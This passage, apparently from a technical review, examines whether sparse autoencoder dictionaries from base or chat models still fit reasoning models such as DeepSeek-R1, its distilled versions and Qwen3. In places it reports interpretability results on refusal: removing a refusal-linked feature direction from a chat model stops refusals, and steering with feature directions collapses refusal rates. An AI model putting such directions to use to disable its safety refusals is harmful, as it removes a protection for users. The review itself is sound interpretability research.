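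This makes repair an attractive option for reasoning models, but the experiment measured only reconstruction, loss and sparsity. The team didn't check whether the fine-tuned features were as interpretable as those of a new SAE. It also didn't try the repair on Gemma v1 2B, the model that needed it most, or use conversations as the training text. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a short repair works after a large change in the weights, or whether the features' old labels still apply afterwards.

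### Models fine-tuned on mathematics and code

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student project, included the closest of these early tests to reasoning training. It applied a Mistral-7B dictionary to MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. It also applied a Gemma-2b dictionary to a version fine-tuned on Python code. That version started from Gemma's chat model, so it was two rounds of training away from the base model.

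The project first compared each base model's activations with the fine-tuned model's on the same tokens. The average cosine similarity was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma, and transfer followed the same pattern:

| Measure | Mistral, base | Mistral, mathematics | Gemma, base | Gemma, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Explained variance | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |
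| Increase in loss | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |

Nearly half the features in the Gemma dictionary were never active on the base model in the sample. Almost all of these became active on the Python model, but only weakly. One would expect this if the activations had moved outside the region the SAE was trained on.

The project also sampled about 1,000 individual features from each dictionary and correlated each feature's activity in the two models across tokens. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About 10% of the Gemma features scored above 0.8, so some may have kept their meaning even though the dictionary as a whole failed. But the project did not include reading the passages that activated these features, and its write-up notes that the high correlations could be noise.

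A further measure, logit similarity, gave a much better result for Gemma but is weak evidence about transfer. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix gives the direction's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. The project correlated these effects between the base and fine-tuned models and got an average of 0.9996 for Mistral and 0.952 for Gemma. But both calculations used the same decoder direction, so the result mainly shows that the output matrix had barely changed, a correction the project itself added. It doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model still used the direction in the same way.

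The Mistral result is encouraging for reasoning models, but it tests only the effect of the change in weights. The evaluation text came from the SAE's original training data, so the mathematics model was not solving problems during the test. The SAE also was not compared with one trained on the mathematics model itself.

### Training text or model?

Galichin and colleagues measured the effects of changing the text and changing the weights separately, using six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They tested each pair at three depths, with TopK dictionaries of 65,536 features, 100 of them active per token. Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations increased unexplained variance by about 5%, apparently in percentage points, and then switching to the chat model added 2–3%. Native dictionaries trained on conversations did about 9%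 better than the transferred ones.

Less than half of the transferred dictionaries' decline therefore came from the change in weights. The exact split depends on which of the two changes comes first, and the comparison does not include the chat model on web text. On the Qwen2.5 models, neither change caused much decline, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to large amounts of conversation in the base models' training data.

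They also found that the dictionary can still partly reconstruct activations that have shifted considerably. On identical web text, 13–17% of tokens had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the base and chat models' activations. For these tokens, the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so its reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. However, the features active for the two models often differed, with an overlap of only 10–50%. The dictionary apparently reconstructed the chat activations using different combinations of the same learned features.

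*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines the same question for a chat model's refusal direction, which matters in practice. This direction is the difference between the model's average activation at the end of harmful instructions and at the end of harmless ones. Kissane's team trained two SAEs on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one using the Pile and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens.

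The Pile dictionary explained 75.4% of the variance on conversations, compared with 81.2% for the conversation dictionary. The dictionaries differed much more on refusal. One feature from the conversation dictionary approximated the refusal direction about as well as 32 features from the Pile dictionary. Removing that feature's direction from the model also prevented refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest feature in the Pile dictionary seemed to represent harmful subjects in general, and was often active on words such as "bomb". Harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, which could explain why that dictionary had no separate feature for them.

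The team then trained SAEs on the base model to compare the effects of text and model. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the training text mattered more than the model for this direction.

That order may not hold for reconstruction as a whole. On the same chat model, using the wrong text lowered explained variance on conversations by about 6 points, while using the wrong model in the earlier swap experiment lowered it by 17 points on the Pile. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because L0 differed within both pairs. The refusal result also comes from one small model, with a single SAE for each combination of text and model. Still, the result suggests a useful experiment for reasoning models, which is to train a dictionary on the base model as it processes reasoning traces,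 then test it on the reasoning model.

### Differences between layers

Most of the early tests used a middle layer, which later work suggests was a favourable choice. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Such a model fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained TopK dictionaries on the base and instruction-tuned versions and ran both sets on the instruction-tuned model.

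At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two dictionaries were almost equally good. At layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary raised the loss much more than the native one. The same happened when the model generated responses to instructions, although these were only 30 tokens long. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base dictionary fails to capture directions at the deepest layer that are important for following instructions. It's unclear whether transfer would fail at the same depth in an ordinary left-to-right model.

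One ordinary model does show poor reconstruction at its last layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applied a dictionary built for Qwen3-1.7B-Base to Qwen3-1.7B with thinking turned off. On the final prompt token of 549 questions, explained variance was 0.50 and the reconstruction cosine was 0.72. Kazei had no score from a dictionary trained on Qwen3-1.7B itself or from the base model for comparison, so transfer may not be the cause. An earlier check gave 0.82 and 0.90, but Kazei found that it had used activations from a layer the dictionary wasn't built for, so high reconstruction scores evidently don't guarantee that a dictionary is applied to the right layer.

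A feature from this dictionary could still steer the model. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added the direction of a feature linked to refusals. When strong enough, this made a typical refusal opening, such as "As", the most likely first word in all 30 cases, but only about 30% of the answers became refusals. Kazei intervened just before the output, where a direction can raise a word's score almost directly, so this is weak evidence that the feature has kept a deeper causal role.

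### Conditions for transfer

Researchers now often use base dictionaries on chat models as a matter of course. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's base model, to conversations in later versions of the model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses base dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B's chat model and cites the swap experiment and *Gemma Scope* as justification. Doing the same with a reasoning model assumes that the conditions behind the earlier successes still hold, and each of these can be checked:

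| Condition | Check on the reasoning model |
|---|---|
| Training moved the activations only slightly | Compare the parent's and the reasoning model's activations on identical tokens. An average cosine of 0.965 went with success and 0.669 with failure, but these are only two cases. |
| Outlier tokens are rare and excluded | Report scores with and without them, and check whether the markers around the reasoning have become outliers. |
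| The dictionary is not at the deepest layer | Compare it with a native dictionary at several depths, including the last layer. |
| The text resembles the dictionary's training text | Score ordinary text and reasoning traces separately, and check whether the error grows as a trace gets longer. |
| The intended use needs good overall reconstruction, not one particular feature | For a particular feature, compare where it is active and what steering with it does in both models. |

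## How well older dictionaries reconstruct reasoning models

Researchers have checked these conditions far less often on reasoning models than on chat models. One published comparison tests a base model's dictionary on a small model before and after a short run of reinforcement learning. Another check covers a hybrid model with its thinking mode off. No direct test appears to exist for long reinforcement learning or for distillation from R1.

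### A frozen dictionary during reinforcement learning

The before-and-after comparison comes from a project that needed the dictionary to keep working. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, used a dictionary to improve reinforcement learning itself. The usual algorithm, GRPO, which DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, gives every token in a response the same credit for the final answer. The new method adjusts that credit token by token. It encodes the model's activations with a base-model dictionary, then compares each token's features with those in other responses to the same question. Tokens that resemble the correct responses more than the incorrect ones get extra credit:

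$$A_t = A + \alpha\,\hat{S}_t$$

Here $A$ is the response's score relative to its group, $\hat{S}_t$ is the standardised difference in similarity for token $t$, and $\alpha$ was 2.

The comparisons are only meaningful if the dictionary keeps fitting the model throughout reinforcement learning, so the team tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The dictionary reads the residual stream after layer 21 of 28 and has 65,536 features, of which an average of 8 are active per token. The team trained it on educational web pages and froze it during reinforcement learning. They then fed the same mathematics and code responses to the model before and after reinforcement learning, so any difference comes from the weights. They ran the test with GRPO, which limits how far each token's probability can move in one update, and with GSPO, a variant that applies the limit to the probability of the whole response.

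| Text | Model | Reconstruction cosine | Unexplained squared length (calculated) | Top 1,000 features retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Before training | 0.957 | 8.4% | – |
| Mathematics | After GRPO | 0.932 | 13.1% | 94.3% |
| Mathematics | After GSPO | 0.940 | 11.6% | 94.8% |
| Code | Before training | 0.952 | 9.4% | – |
| Code | After GRPO | 0.945 | 10.7% | 96.6% |
| Code | After GSPO | 0.949 | 9.9% | 97.1% |

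The fourth column is $1 - \cos^2$, calculated from the published cosines. This is the share of the activation's squared length that a reconstruction misses if it has the best possible length for its direction. The percentages are approximate because the cosines are averages over tokens.

The change is hard to call negligible, although Zhao and colleagues describe the decrease in cosine as modest. On mathematics after GRPO, the unexplained share rose by 4.7 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Galichin and colleagues measured a smaller change of 2–3 points when they switched from a base model to its chat version. This doesn't mean that reasoning training disturbs a model more than chat training does, because the two studies used different metrics and very different dictionaries (Galichin's had 100 active features per token).

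The loss was much smaller on code. The team trained separate models for mathematics and code but doesn't specify which produced the code figures. Training on code may have disturbed the activations less than training on mathematics, or the code figures may come from a model trained only on mathematics.

### What the high cosines may hide

A cosine of 0.957 is surprisingly high for a dictionary with only 8 active features per token. The team's dictionary for Qwen3-4B-Base uses twice as many and reaches only 0.799 on mathematics. One possible explanation is that the smaller model's activations share a large component, which a dictionary can reproduce with its constant offset alone.

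That would make the drop after training more serious than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that the common component accounts for 80% of the squared length and the dictionary always reconstructs it perfectly. Before training, the dictionary would then miss 42% of the part that varies between tokens, and after GRPO it would miss 66%. The true share of the common component could be much lower than 80%. Explained variance would show how serious the drop is, but Zhao and colleagues measured reconstruction only by cosine.

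They also didn't train a native dictionary on the finished model. The score before training is a good substitute for a native dictionary's score if the model's activations are as easy to reconstruct after training as before. This was roughly true of Mistral's base and chat models, but it might not be true here. If it isn't, some of the decline would appear even with a newly trained dictionary.

The comparison leaves out the other effect of reasoning training, the change in the text the model writes. The responses apparently came from the base model, since the scores before training match those the team gives for the base model's own responses. In a related experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote 32,275 responses to the mathematics training problems, averaging about 1,360 tokens, while DeepSeek-AI's supervised examples were about four times as long. The prompts also contained worked examples in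 plain text, so the comparison didn't test the dictionary on a chat template or on markers around the reasoning.

There is also no score on web text, so we don't know how much worse reconstruction gets when moving from web pages to mathematics, even for the base model. Separating the effects of text and weights requires four pairings of model and text. The experiment covers only two of them, the old model and the new one, both on the old model's responses.

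The related experiment provides a hint about the effect of the training text. The team trained another dictionary with 65,536 features on the base model's own mathematics responses, and used it in place of the web-trained one during reinforcement learning. The resulting model averaged 40.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.7% to 39.8% across three runs with different seeds that used the web-trained dictionary. Training the dictionary on mathematics therefore improved the final model's accuracy little, if at all, but the team gave no reconstruction score for the second dictionary.

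### Common features and rare ones

The last column of the table shows that 94–97% of the base model's 1,000 most frequently active features were still in the top 1,000 after training. This is reassuring about the features most often active on mathematics and code, but they make up only 1.5% of the dictionary.

The measure doesn't cover the other 64,536 features. On average 8 features are active per token, so the thousandth most common one can be active on at most 0.8% of tokens, and most of the dictionary must be far rarer. A feature for noticing a mistake could easily be among these rarer features. It could become ten times as frequent, or stop working, without affecting the overlap.

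A feature can also stay in the top 1,000 while becoming active on different tokens. Galichin and colleagues found that the base and chat models often had quite different active features on the same token, at least where the activations had shifted a lot. On the other hand, a feature that slipped from rank 990 to rank 1,010 would count as lost even if its behaviour had barely changed. Zhao and colleagues gave both models identical text, so they could have compared the active features token by token, which would have been a much stronger test.

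The test also could not show a change in L0, because the encoder selected activations by their rank within each batch, which fixed the average L0 at 8, instead of using a threshold calibrated on the base model.

### A short run with an unusual training signal

The model did improve during training. Its accuracy on the training problems under GRPO rose from 15.8% after one hour to 28.7% after 5.7 hours, so the dictionary didn't survive merely because nothing had happened. But the run was short compared with the training of a model like R1-Zero:

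| | Qwen3-1.7B-Base in *SAEPO* | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 250 | 10,400 |
| Responses per question | 8 | 16 |
| Coefficient of the penalty for drift | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Reference model for the penalty | Fixed at the starting model | Replaced every 400 steps |

Training steps are hard to compare across models of such different sizes, but "wait" became common in R1-Zero's responses only after step 8,000, and a run of 250 steps under a stronger penalty may never reach a comparable stage. There is no reason to expect the error to keep growing at the same rate, though if it did, a long run would ruin the dictionary. Most of the drift might come early, as the model learns the required answer format, or late, as it develops new reasoning habits. Distinguishing these possibilities would require scores from a series of checkpoints, not just from the start and end of a short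 run.

The dictionary had also helped to train the model it was later tested on. The training rewarded tokens whose features matched those in correct responses. It didn't directly reward accurate reconstruction, because the algorithm treated the feature scores as fixed numbers when it updated the weights. But it might still have favoured text that the old features described well, which would make the dictionary look more stable than it would under ordinary reinforcement learning, or it might equally have pushed the model further from its starting point. Zhao and colleagues had also trained models with plain GRPO and plain GSPO, so the obvious control was to run the same check on those models.

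Reconstruction was not measured after training for two larger models, whose dictionaries were less accurate to begin with. On the base models' mathematics responses, the cosine was 0.799 for Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.847 for OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. By the same arithmetic, these dictionaries missed about 36% and 28% of the squared length. Both models trained for 1,000 steps with smaller batches, so they saw 64,000 responses in total, as the 1.7B model did.

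These dictionaries were useful despite their weak reconstruction. The largest gain on the mathematics benchmarks was for OLMo-3-7B, whose average rose from 35.3% with plain GRPO to 41.9% with the dictionary. Comparing responses to the same question requires features that separate good steps from bad ones, and a dictionary can supply those even if it fails to reconstruct much of the activation. A high or low reconstruction cosine is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary is good enough for a particular job.

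### Qwen-Scope and hybrid models

Public dictionaries now make it easy to apply base-model features to reasoning models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) is Alibaba's collection for its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. It covers every layer of seven models, and its dictionaries have 32,000 to 128,000 features each and an L0 of 50 or 100. The dictionaries were trained on the base model in every case except Qwen3.5-27B, where they were trained on the instruction-tuned version.

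The Qwen Team presents the collection as tools for developing models, including during post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the team penalized language-specific features to stop a model from switching languages mid-answer. In reinforcement learning, it strengthened features linked to repetition to produce endlessly repetitive outputs, then used these as failures for the model to learn from. Both uses rely on particular features still working as the weights change, but they could succeed even if the dictionary as a whole reconstructed the trained model badly.

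Other applications in *Qwen-Scope* depend even less on transfer. Its toxicity classifier runs text through the base model, so the dictionary isn't applied to a different model. For safety training, the team used the dictionary to find features that the existing examples didn't activate, then wrote new examples to activate them. The resulting model could benefit from those examples even if the dictionary no longer fitted it.

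No model in the collection has dictionaries for both its base and post-trained versions, so a full transfer test of a base dictionary would require training a native one for the post-trained model. During training, the Qwen Team also removed activations with extremely large norms, which occurred most often on the first token of a text in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, so the dictionaries never learned to reconstruct them. This matters if reasoning training creates new outliers, and full R1 has some unusual high-norm tokens of its own.

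Kazei's low score for the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B came from one of these dictionaries, the one with 50 active features for the base model's last layer. The score is weak evidence about reasoning, because it was measured with thinking mode off and before the model had written anything. The test also used only questions that the model went on to refuse or answer wrongly.

The final prompt token, where Kazei read the activations, is also an unusual place to test a base dictionary. When thinking is off, Qwen3's standard chat template ends the prompt with an empty reasoning block, so the last token is a line break after the marker that closes it. Ordinary pretraining text would contain little like this. The low score could come from this position, from the last layer (where DLM-Scope's base dictionary also failed), or from changes to the weights.

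Kazei's explained variance may not be the usual kind either. It is close to the square of the cosine ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$), as it was in the earlier check on the wrong layer, which gave an explained variance of 0.82 and a cosine of 0.90 ($0.90^2 = 0.81$). We would expect this if each vector's error were divided by roughly the vector's own squared length, rather than by the variance across questions. All the activations came from the end of the same template and probably have a lot in common, so the dictionary might score well below 0.50 if measured against the variance across questions.

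Testing this model further would take fairly little compute, because the collection already has dictionaries for all 28 layers and the model can answer with or without thinking using the same weights. A researcher could measure the dictionaries' reconstruction error at every layer of the base and post-trained models, using web text, short answers and reasoning traces. This would show whether the poor result is specific to the last layer, and whether the error grows as a trace gets longer. It wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because Qwen3-1.7B also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations after the base stage.

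### Distillation and long reinforcement learning

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of a base Llama or Qwen dictionary with a native dictionary on an R1-distilled model as it writes reasoning traces. This is the most important gap in the evidence on reconstruction, because most researchers study distilled models.

The *SAEPO* result can't fill this gap, because distillation trains a model on another model's text, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own responses. The distilled models also trained on roughly 100 to 150 times as much text, assuming responses in the 1.7B run kept their initial average length. That run would then have used about 90 million tokens, while the distilled models went two or three times through DeepSeek-AI's supervised set of about 4.3 billion. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also started with five times the learning rate. These differences make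 a larger shift plausible, but don't show that one happened.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the natural model for the missing test, because Llama Scope covers its parent. *Qwen-Scope* covers Qwen3-8B-Base, which DeepSeek-AI later trained on traces from an updated R1 to make DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The Qwen models that DeepSeek-AI released alongside R1 have parents from the older Qwen2.5 family, so the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries don't fit them.

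No one appears to have tested an older dictionary on full R1 or R1-Zero either. That would require a dictionary for DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the cost alone may explain why it hasn't been done. It would be more practical to test a dictionary on a smaller open model, using checkpoints saved during a training run of several thousand steps. This would also show when the old dictionary begins to fail, if it does.

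## Dictionaries trained on DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models

Developers have released several dictionaries trained directly on reasoning models since early 2025. The releases contain few reconstruction scores, and none appears to include a test of a base-model or chat-model dictionary on the same activations. But they do show what these dictionaries learn, and some already provide most of what such a test would need.

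### Goodfire's dictionaries for R1

*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (April 2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two SAEs trained on layer 37 activations from the full R1. Goodfire trained one on activations over its own reasoning dataset and the other on activations over OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. Few researchers can run a model of this size, so Goodfire also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Some early results may be unreliable because, according to Goodfire's model card, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the first upload of the "logic" SAE was wrong and was replaced on 17 April.

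The native dictionaries, trained on reasoning text, contain features for backtracking and other behaviors typical of reasoning models. This doesn't show that older dictionaries built on base or chat models lack those features.

R1 was also harder to steer than Goodfire expected. Goodfire normally starts steering at the first token of a response, but this failed with R1. Steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Towards the end of that opening, Goodfire found tokens with far stronger activations than normal, which in other models it usually sees at the start of the response. The mix of active features also shifted strongly between the prompt (including this opening), the rest of the reasoning trace and the final answer.

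More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 came to process this familiar opening as part of the prompt. Alternatively, steering from the first token might disturb the high-norm tokens and so disrupt everything after them. Researchers could test this by steering from the start but skipping those tokens.

Whatever their cause, these tokens would complicate a transfer test. Unlike most of the outliers in the Mistral chat model, R1's come several words into the response, so a test that drops only line breaks and the first token would still include them. It would be safer to exclude tokens by the length of their activation vectors, and to score the prompt, reasoning trace and answer separately.

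Goodfire also found that some R1 features respond unusually to strong steering. Raising a feature's strength usually makes a model fixate on the concept until its output becomes incoherent. With these features, the output went from fixation back to what it would have been without steering, and became incoherent only at even higher strengths. Goodfire suggests that reasoning training gives a model some internal signal of its own confusion, which leads it to change course. But R1 may instead be correcting its text, writing "wait" and starting again after something odd, as it would after any other mistake. Reading the steered traces would help separate these explanations, because a return to normal without any visible correction would favour Goodfire's.

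### Is R1 qualitatively different?

Goodfire concludes from its early experiments that R1 is "qualitatively different" from non-reasoning models. The evidence for this is thin, because Goodfire compares R1 with its general experience of steering other models, which may differ from R1 in size and architecture as well as in training. It did not compare its R1 SAE with one for DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1's parent model, or report steering that model. It also says it had not systematically investigated how often the two steering effects occur or what causes them.

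Researchers could run a controlled comparison without a second dictionary by adding directions from the R1 dictionary to DeepSeek-V3-Base at layer 37 while it continues the same traces. If strong steering also returned that model to its original behaviour, reasoning training could not be the cause. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the directions might fit the base model badly.

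Some evidence suggests that steering can lose its effect at high strengths in other models too. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with features linked to refusal. The share of unsafe requests that the models refused rose with the steering coefficient, peaked at about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell almost to zero. The team notes that earlier research on steering found a similar curve. However, the team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so gibberish and an ordinary answer would both count as a failure to refuse. The Qwen3 models have also had reasoning training, so although the result makes the loss of effect less surprising, it doesn't show that non-reasoning models go back to normal before they become incoherent.

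### Dictionaries for the distilled models

Distilled models take much less compute to study. EleutherAI released SAEs for the smallest one (*sae-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k*), and OpenMOSS released SAEs for the 8B Llama model (*Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*). In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two SAEs for the 7B Qwen model, one for thinking mode and one for no-thinking mode.

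| Model | Where the SAE reads | Features | Training text | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Feedforward outputs, several layers | About 65,000 | Educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) | 32 features per token |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Residual stream, including layer 15 | 32,768 | Web text, reasoning text or half of each | A threshold for each feature |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, thinking | Residual stream, layer 13 | 65,536 | Mathematics with traces, 108 million tokens | 20 features per token |
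| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, no thinking | Residual stream, layer 13 | 65,536 | Mathematics without traces, 65 million tokens | 20 features per token |

EleutherAI trained its SAEs on a reasoning model's activations, using web text and no reasoning text. *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns*, an exploratory project, applied these SAEs to the model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems and found features that were strongly active on words typical of reasoning. If the finding holds, web text can be enough to learn such features. But the project included no formal statistical validation. It also appears to have encoded the residual stream, although EleutherAI trained the SAEs on feedforward outputs, so the features may not be meaningful.

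The OpenMOSS release is more useful for questions about transfer. OpenMOSS is a research group at Fudan University, and Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B*, a page on a website for browsing SAE features, dates the release to February 2025. That is earlier than Goodfire's SAEs, which Goodfire calls the first for a "true reasoning model", presumably leaving out distilled ones. (AIRI, a Russian research institute, later trained another SAE for the same Llama model to look for reasoning features.)

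OpenMOSS trained three versions of its dictionaries. Going by the folder names, one used 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, a general text corpus, another used 800 million tokens of OpenR1-Math, and the third used 400 million of each. All three use the same model and the same total amount of text, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the training text. OpenMOSS doesn't seem to have published such a comparison, and its README is only 31 bytes long. The folder names seem more reliable than Neuronpedia's configuration data, which lists SlimPajama as the dataset for the version trained only on OpenR1-Math, probably because someone copied over an old setting.

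The SlimPajama version could also help isolate the effect of distillation. *Llama Scope*, the collection for the base model, used SlimPajama too and includes dictionaries of about the same size. A researcher could run both dictionaries on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the same web pages and reasoning traces, and compare their errors. This would provide most of the direct test that is missing for distilled models, without a new dictionary. The researcher would need to match L0, because *Llama Scope* used a TopK rule, while the configuration of the R1 dictionaries gives each feature its own threshold. The two sets may also differ in how much text they were trained on, which would complicate the comparison.

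A fuller test would need two more dictionaries for the base Llama model, one trained on reasoning traces and one trained with a different random seed as a baseline for matching features. Both would have to be trained, but 800 million tokens is a modest amount for a model of this size.

### Thinking and no-thinking modes

Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of using R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without changing its weights. In thinking mode, the model writes its usual reasoning trace before the solution. In no-thinking mode, the prompt keeps the thinking section empty, so the model writes the solution directly. They trained a separate TopK SAE on each mode's output, using problems from the DeepMath-103K mathematics dataset.

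They then took the 20 features with the highest total activation in each SAE and measured them on three sets of problems: AMC 2023 (easy), AIME 2024 and 2025 (medium), and a sample from OlympiadBench (hard). The word and symbol figures are shares of all tokens that activated any of those 20 features.

| Measure | Thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | About 9.0 | About 11.7 |
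| Highest activation | About 75 | About 60 |
| Share of the 100 strongest activations from one feature, easy | 82% | 37% |
| The same share, hard | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning words, easy / medium / hard | 6.1% / 5.5% / 6.9% | 2.9% / 5.3% / 4.4% |
| Mathematical symbols, easy / medium / hard | 15.6% / 14.6% / 13.1% | 22.3% / 14.5% / 14.0% |

The leading feature in thinking mode was active on intermediate calculations and on phrases such as "Wait, let's see". In no-thinking mode, it was active mainly on the code for formatting formulas. Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking relies on a few intensely active features regardless of the problem's difficulty, while direct answers use a more diffuse set that changes with the problem.

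The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Both SAEs use exactly 20 features per token, so thinking mode is not sparser in the usual sense. The differences in vocabulary are large on easy problems but almost vanish on medium ones. More importantly, each mode has its own dictionary, and even two SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds would learn many different features. The SAEs also had different batch sizes and amounts of training, which could affect how strongly their features activate.

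A better comparison would test each dictionary on both kinds of output. Because the model's weights are the same in both modes, any extra error the no-thinking dictionary made on reasoning traces, relative to the thinking dictionary, would come from its training text and chance differences between training runs. That extra error would give an estimate of how much worse an older dictionary might do on traces even if reasoning training had not changed the model's representations. Cheng and colleagues did not report this test or any reconstruction scores.

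Both dictionaries may also be undertrained. Cheng and colleagues justify the dictionaries' size with a scaling law in which the number of features is proportional to a power of the number of training tokens. They calculate the exponent from a single pair of values, which works only if the constant of proportionality is one. The smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries had a quarter as many features but were trained on roughly 40 to 60 times as much text.

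The team also suppressed three of the thinking dictionary's most active features, one at a time, while the model wrote its trace. With any of them suppressed, the model almost never answered in the required format. Suppressing one of them made the output 454% longer and much more repetitive, with more phrases such as "let me think". Suppressing the leading feature made those phrases less common, which fits its label.

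Cheng and colleagues interpret the longer output as compensation for the lost feature, but it could also reflect general damage. They chose features that carry a lot of the activation, and their results include no control in which they suppressed other features of similar strength. Such a control matters because intervening on an unrelated feature can also have a large effect. When He and colleagues added a random feature's direction to Qwen3-4B, refusals of unsafe requests in one test set fell from 68.5% to 2.3%, although the feature presumably had nothing to do with refusal.

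### Fitting a model to a dictionary

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, moved dictionaries between reasoning models for a different purpose. They wanted to improve R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B cheaply, and used an SAE as part of the training. The method has three steps:

1. Train or obtain an SAE for the feedforward output at a middle layer of a source model. The training text consists of questions with verified answers. The template has a thinking section, but it holds only the answer.
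2. Freeze the SAE and insert it at the same layer of the target model, so that later layers receive its reconstructions. Then train small additional weight matrices, called low-rank adapters, throughout the target model.
3. Remove the SAE and keep the adapters.

The second step minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{y}, y)$$

which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities with the SAE inserted, $\tilde{y}$, differ from those without it, $y$. The source and target must have the same architecture and size. In the main experiments, the source was either the target itself or a version of it that had gone through further reinforcement learning.

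Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of SAE. The "pretrained" SAE was EleutherAI's, unchanged. The "fine-tuned" SAE started from EleutherAI's weights and the "new" one from random weights, and both were trained on activations from the source model, a checkpoint from 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The second and third columns below are calculated from the published scores.

| SAE used | AIME 2024 and 2025 problems solved, out of 60 | Average on the other four benchmarks | Average on all six |
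|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12 | 51.8% | 41.2% |
| Pretrained | 14 | 55.8% | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 20 | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| New | 20 | 54.4% | 47.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that an SAE must be trained on the question set to guide well, and that earlier general training matters little. The difference behind this conclusion comes from six AIME problems. On the other four benchmarks combined, the pretrained SAE did slightly better than either alternative.

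Other results from the same experiments suggest that the difference is mostly noise. When Wang and colleagues varied the source checkpoint from 0 to 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the average with fine-tuned SAEs ranged from 44.4% to 49.5% with no steady trend. It rose from 44.7% at step 0 to 48.0% at step 1, though one step can hardly have altered the source model's features much. The step 0 result is also a cleaner comparison with the pretrained SAE, because fine-tuning exposed the SAE to the question set while the source was still the original model. That result was no better than the pretrained SAE's 45.0%.

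*Resa* is therefore weak evidence against reusing a dictionary, and it doesn't test a base-model dictionary. EleutherAI's SAE was trained on the target model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The SAEs from another model came from later checkpoints, and training adapted the target model to them. The adapters could learn to compensate for a mismatch that would make an ordinary transfer test fail. Measuring the reconstruction error before and after the second step would show how much they compensated.

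Wang and colleagues also tested whether adapters trained on base models work on the reasoning model. They ran the method on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the parent of the distilled model, and on the general Qwen2.5-1.5B, then attached the resulting adapters to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without further training. R1-Distill averaged 47.9% with the adapter from the math model and 47.5% with the one from the general model, about as well as with adapters trained on R1-Distill itself. This suggests that changes learned on a base model can still be useful after distillation. But adapters change a model's weights, and they could transfer even if a dictionary's features no longer fitted.

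Wang and colleagues also counted "reasoning features", which they defined as features active on both markers around the thinking section and on nothing else in the system prompt. Such features might detect only the markers. The team made 26 models, each with an SAE at a different layer, and the best one came from a layer with no reasoning features. They argue that the counts and the models' final scores have similar distributions across layers, each with three clusters centred at nearly the same depths. But the scores varied only from 45.5% to 49.4%, and dividing any nearly flat distribution over 26 layers into three clusters would give centres at about those depths.

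### Post-trained Qwen3 and other recent models

He and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, trained the SAEs for their refusal experiment as part of a larger collection for post-trained Qwen3 models. The collection covers every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models and the first nine layers of the 8B model. They chose post-trained models over the base versions used in *Qwen-Scope* because post-trained models are closer to what people use in practice. They do not report testing whether SAEs trained on the base models fail on the post-trained ones. Their SAEs were also trained on FineWeb-Edu, so the models are closer to practical use but the training text is not. That text included no reasoning traces, although the models can write long ones.

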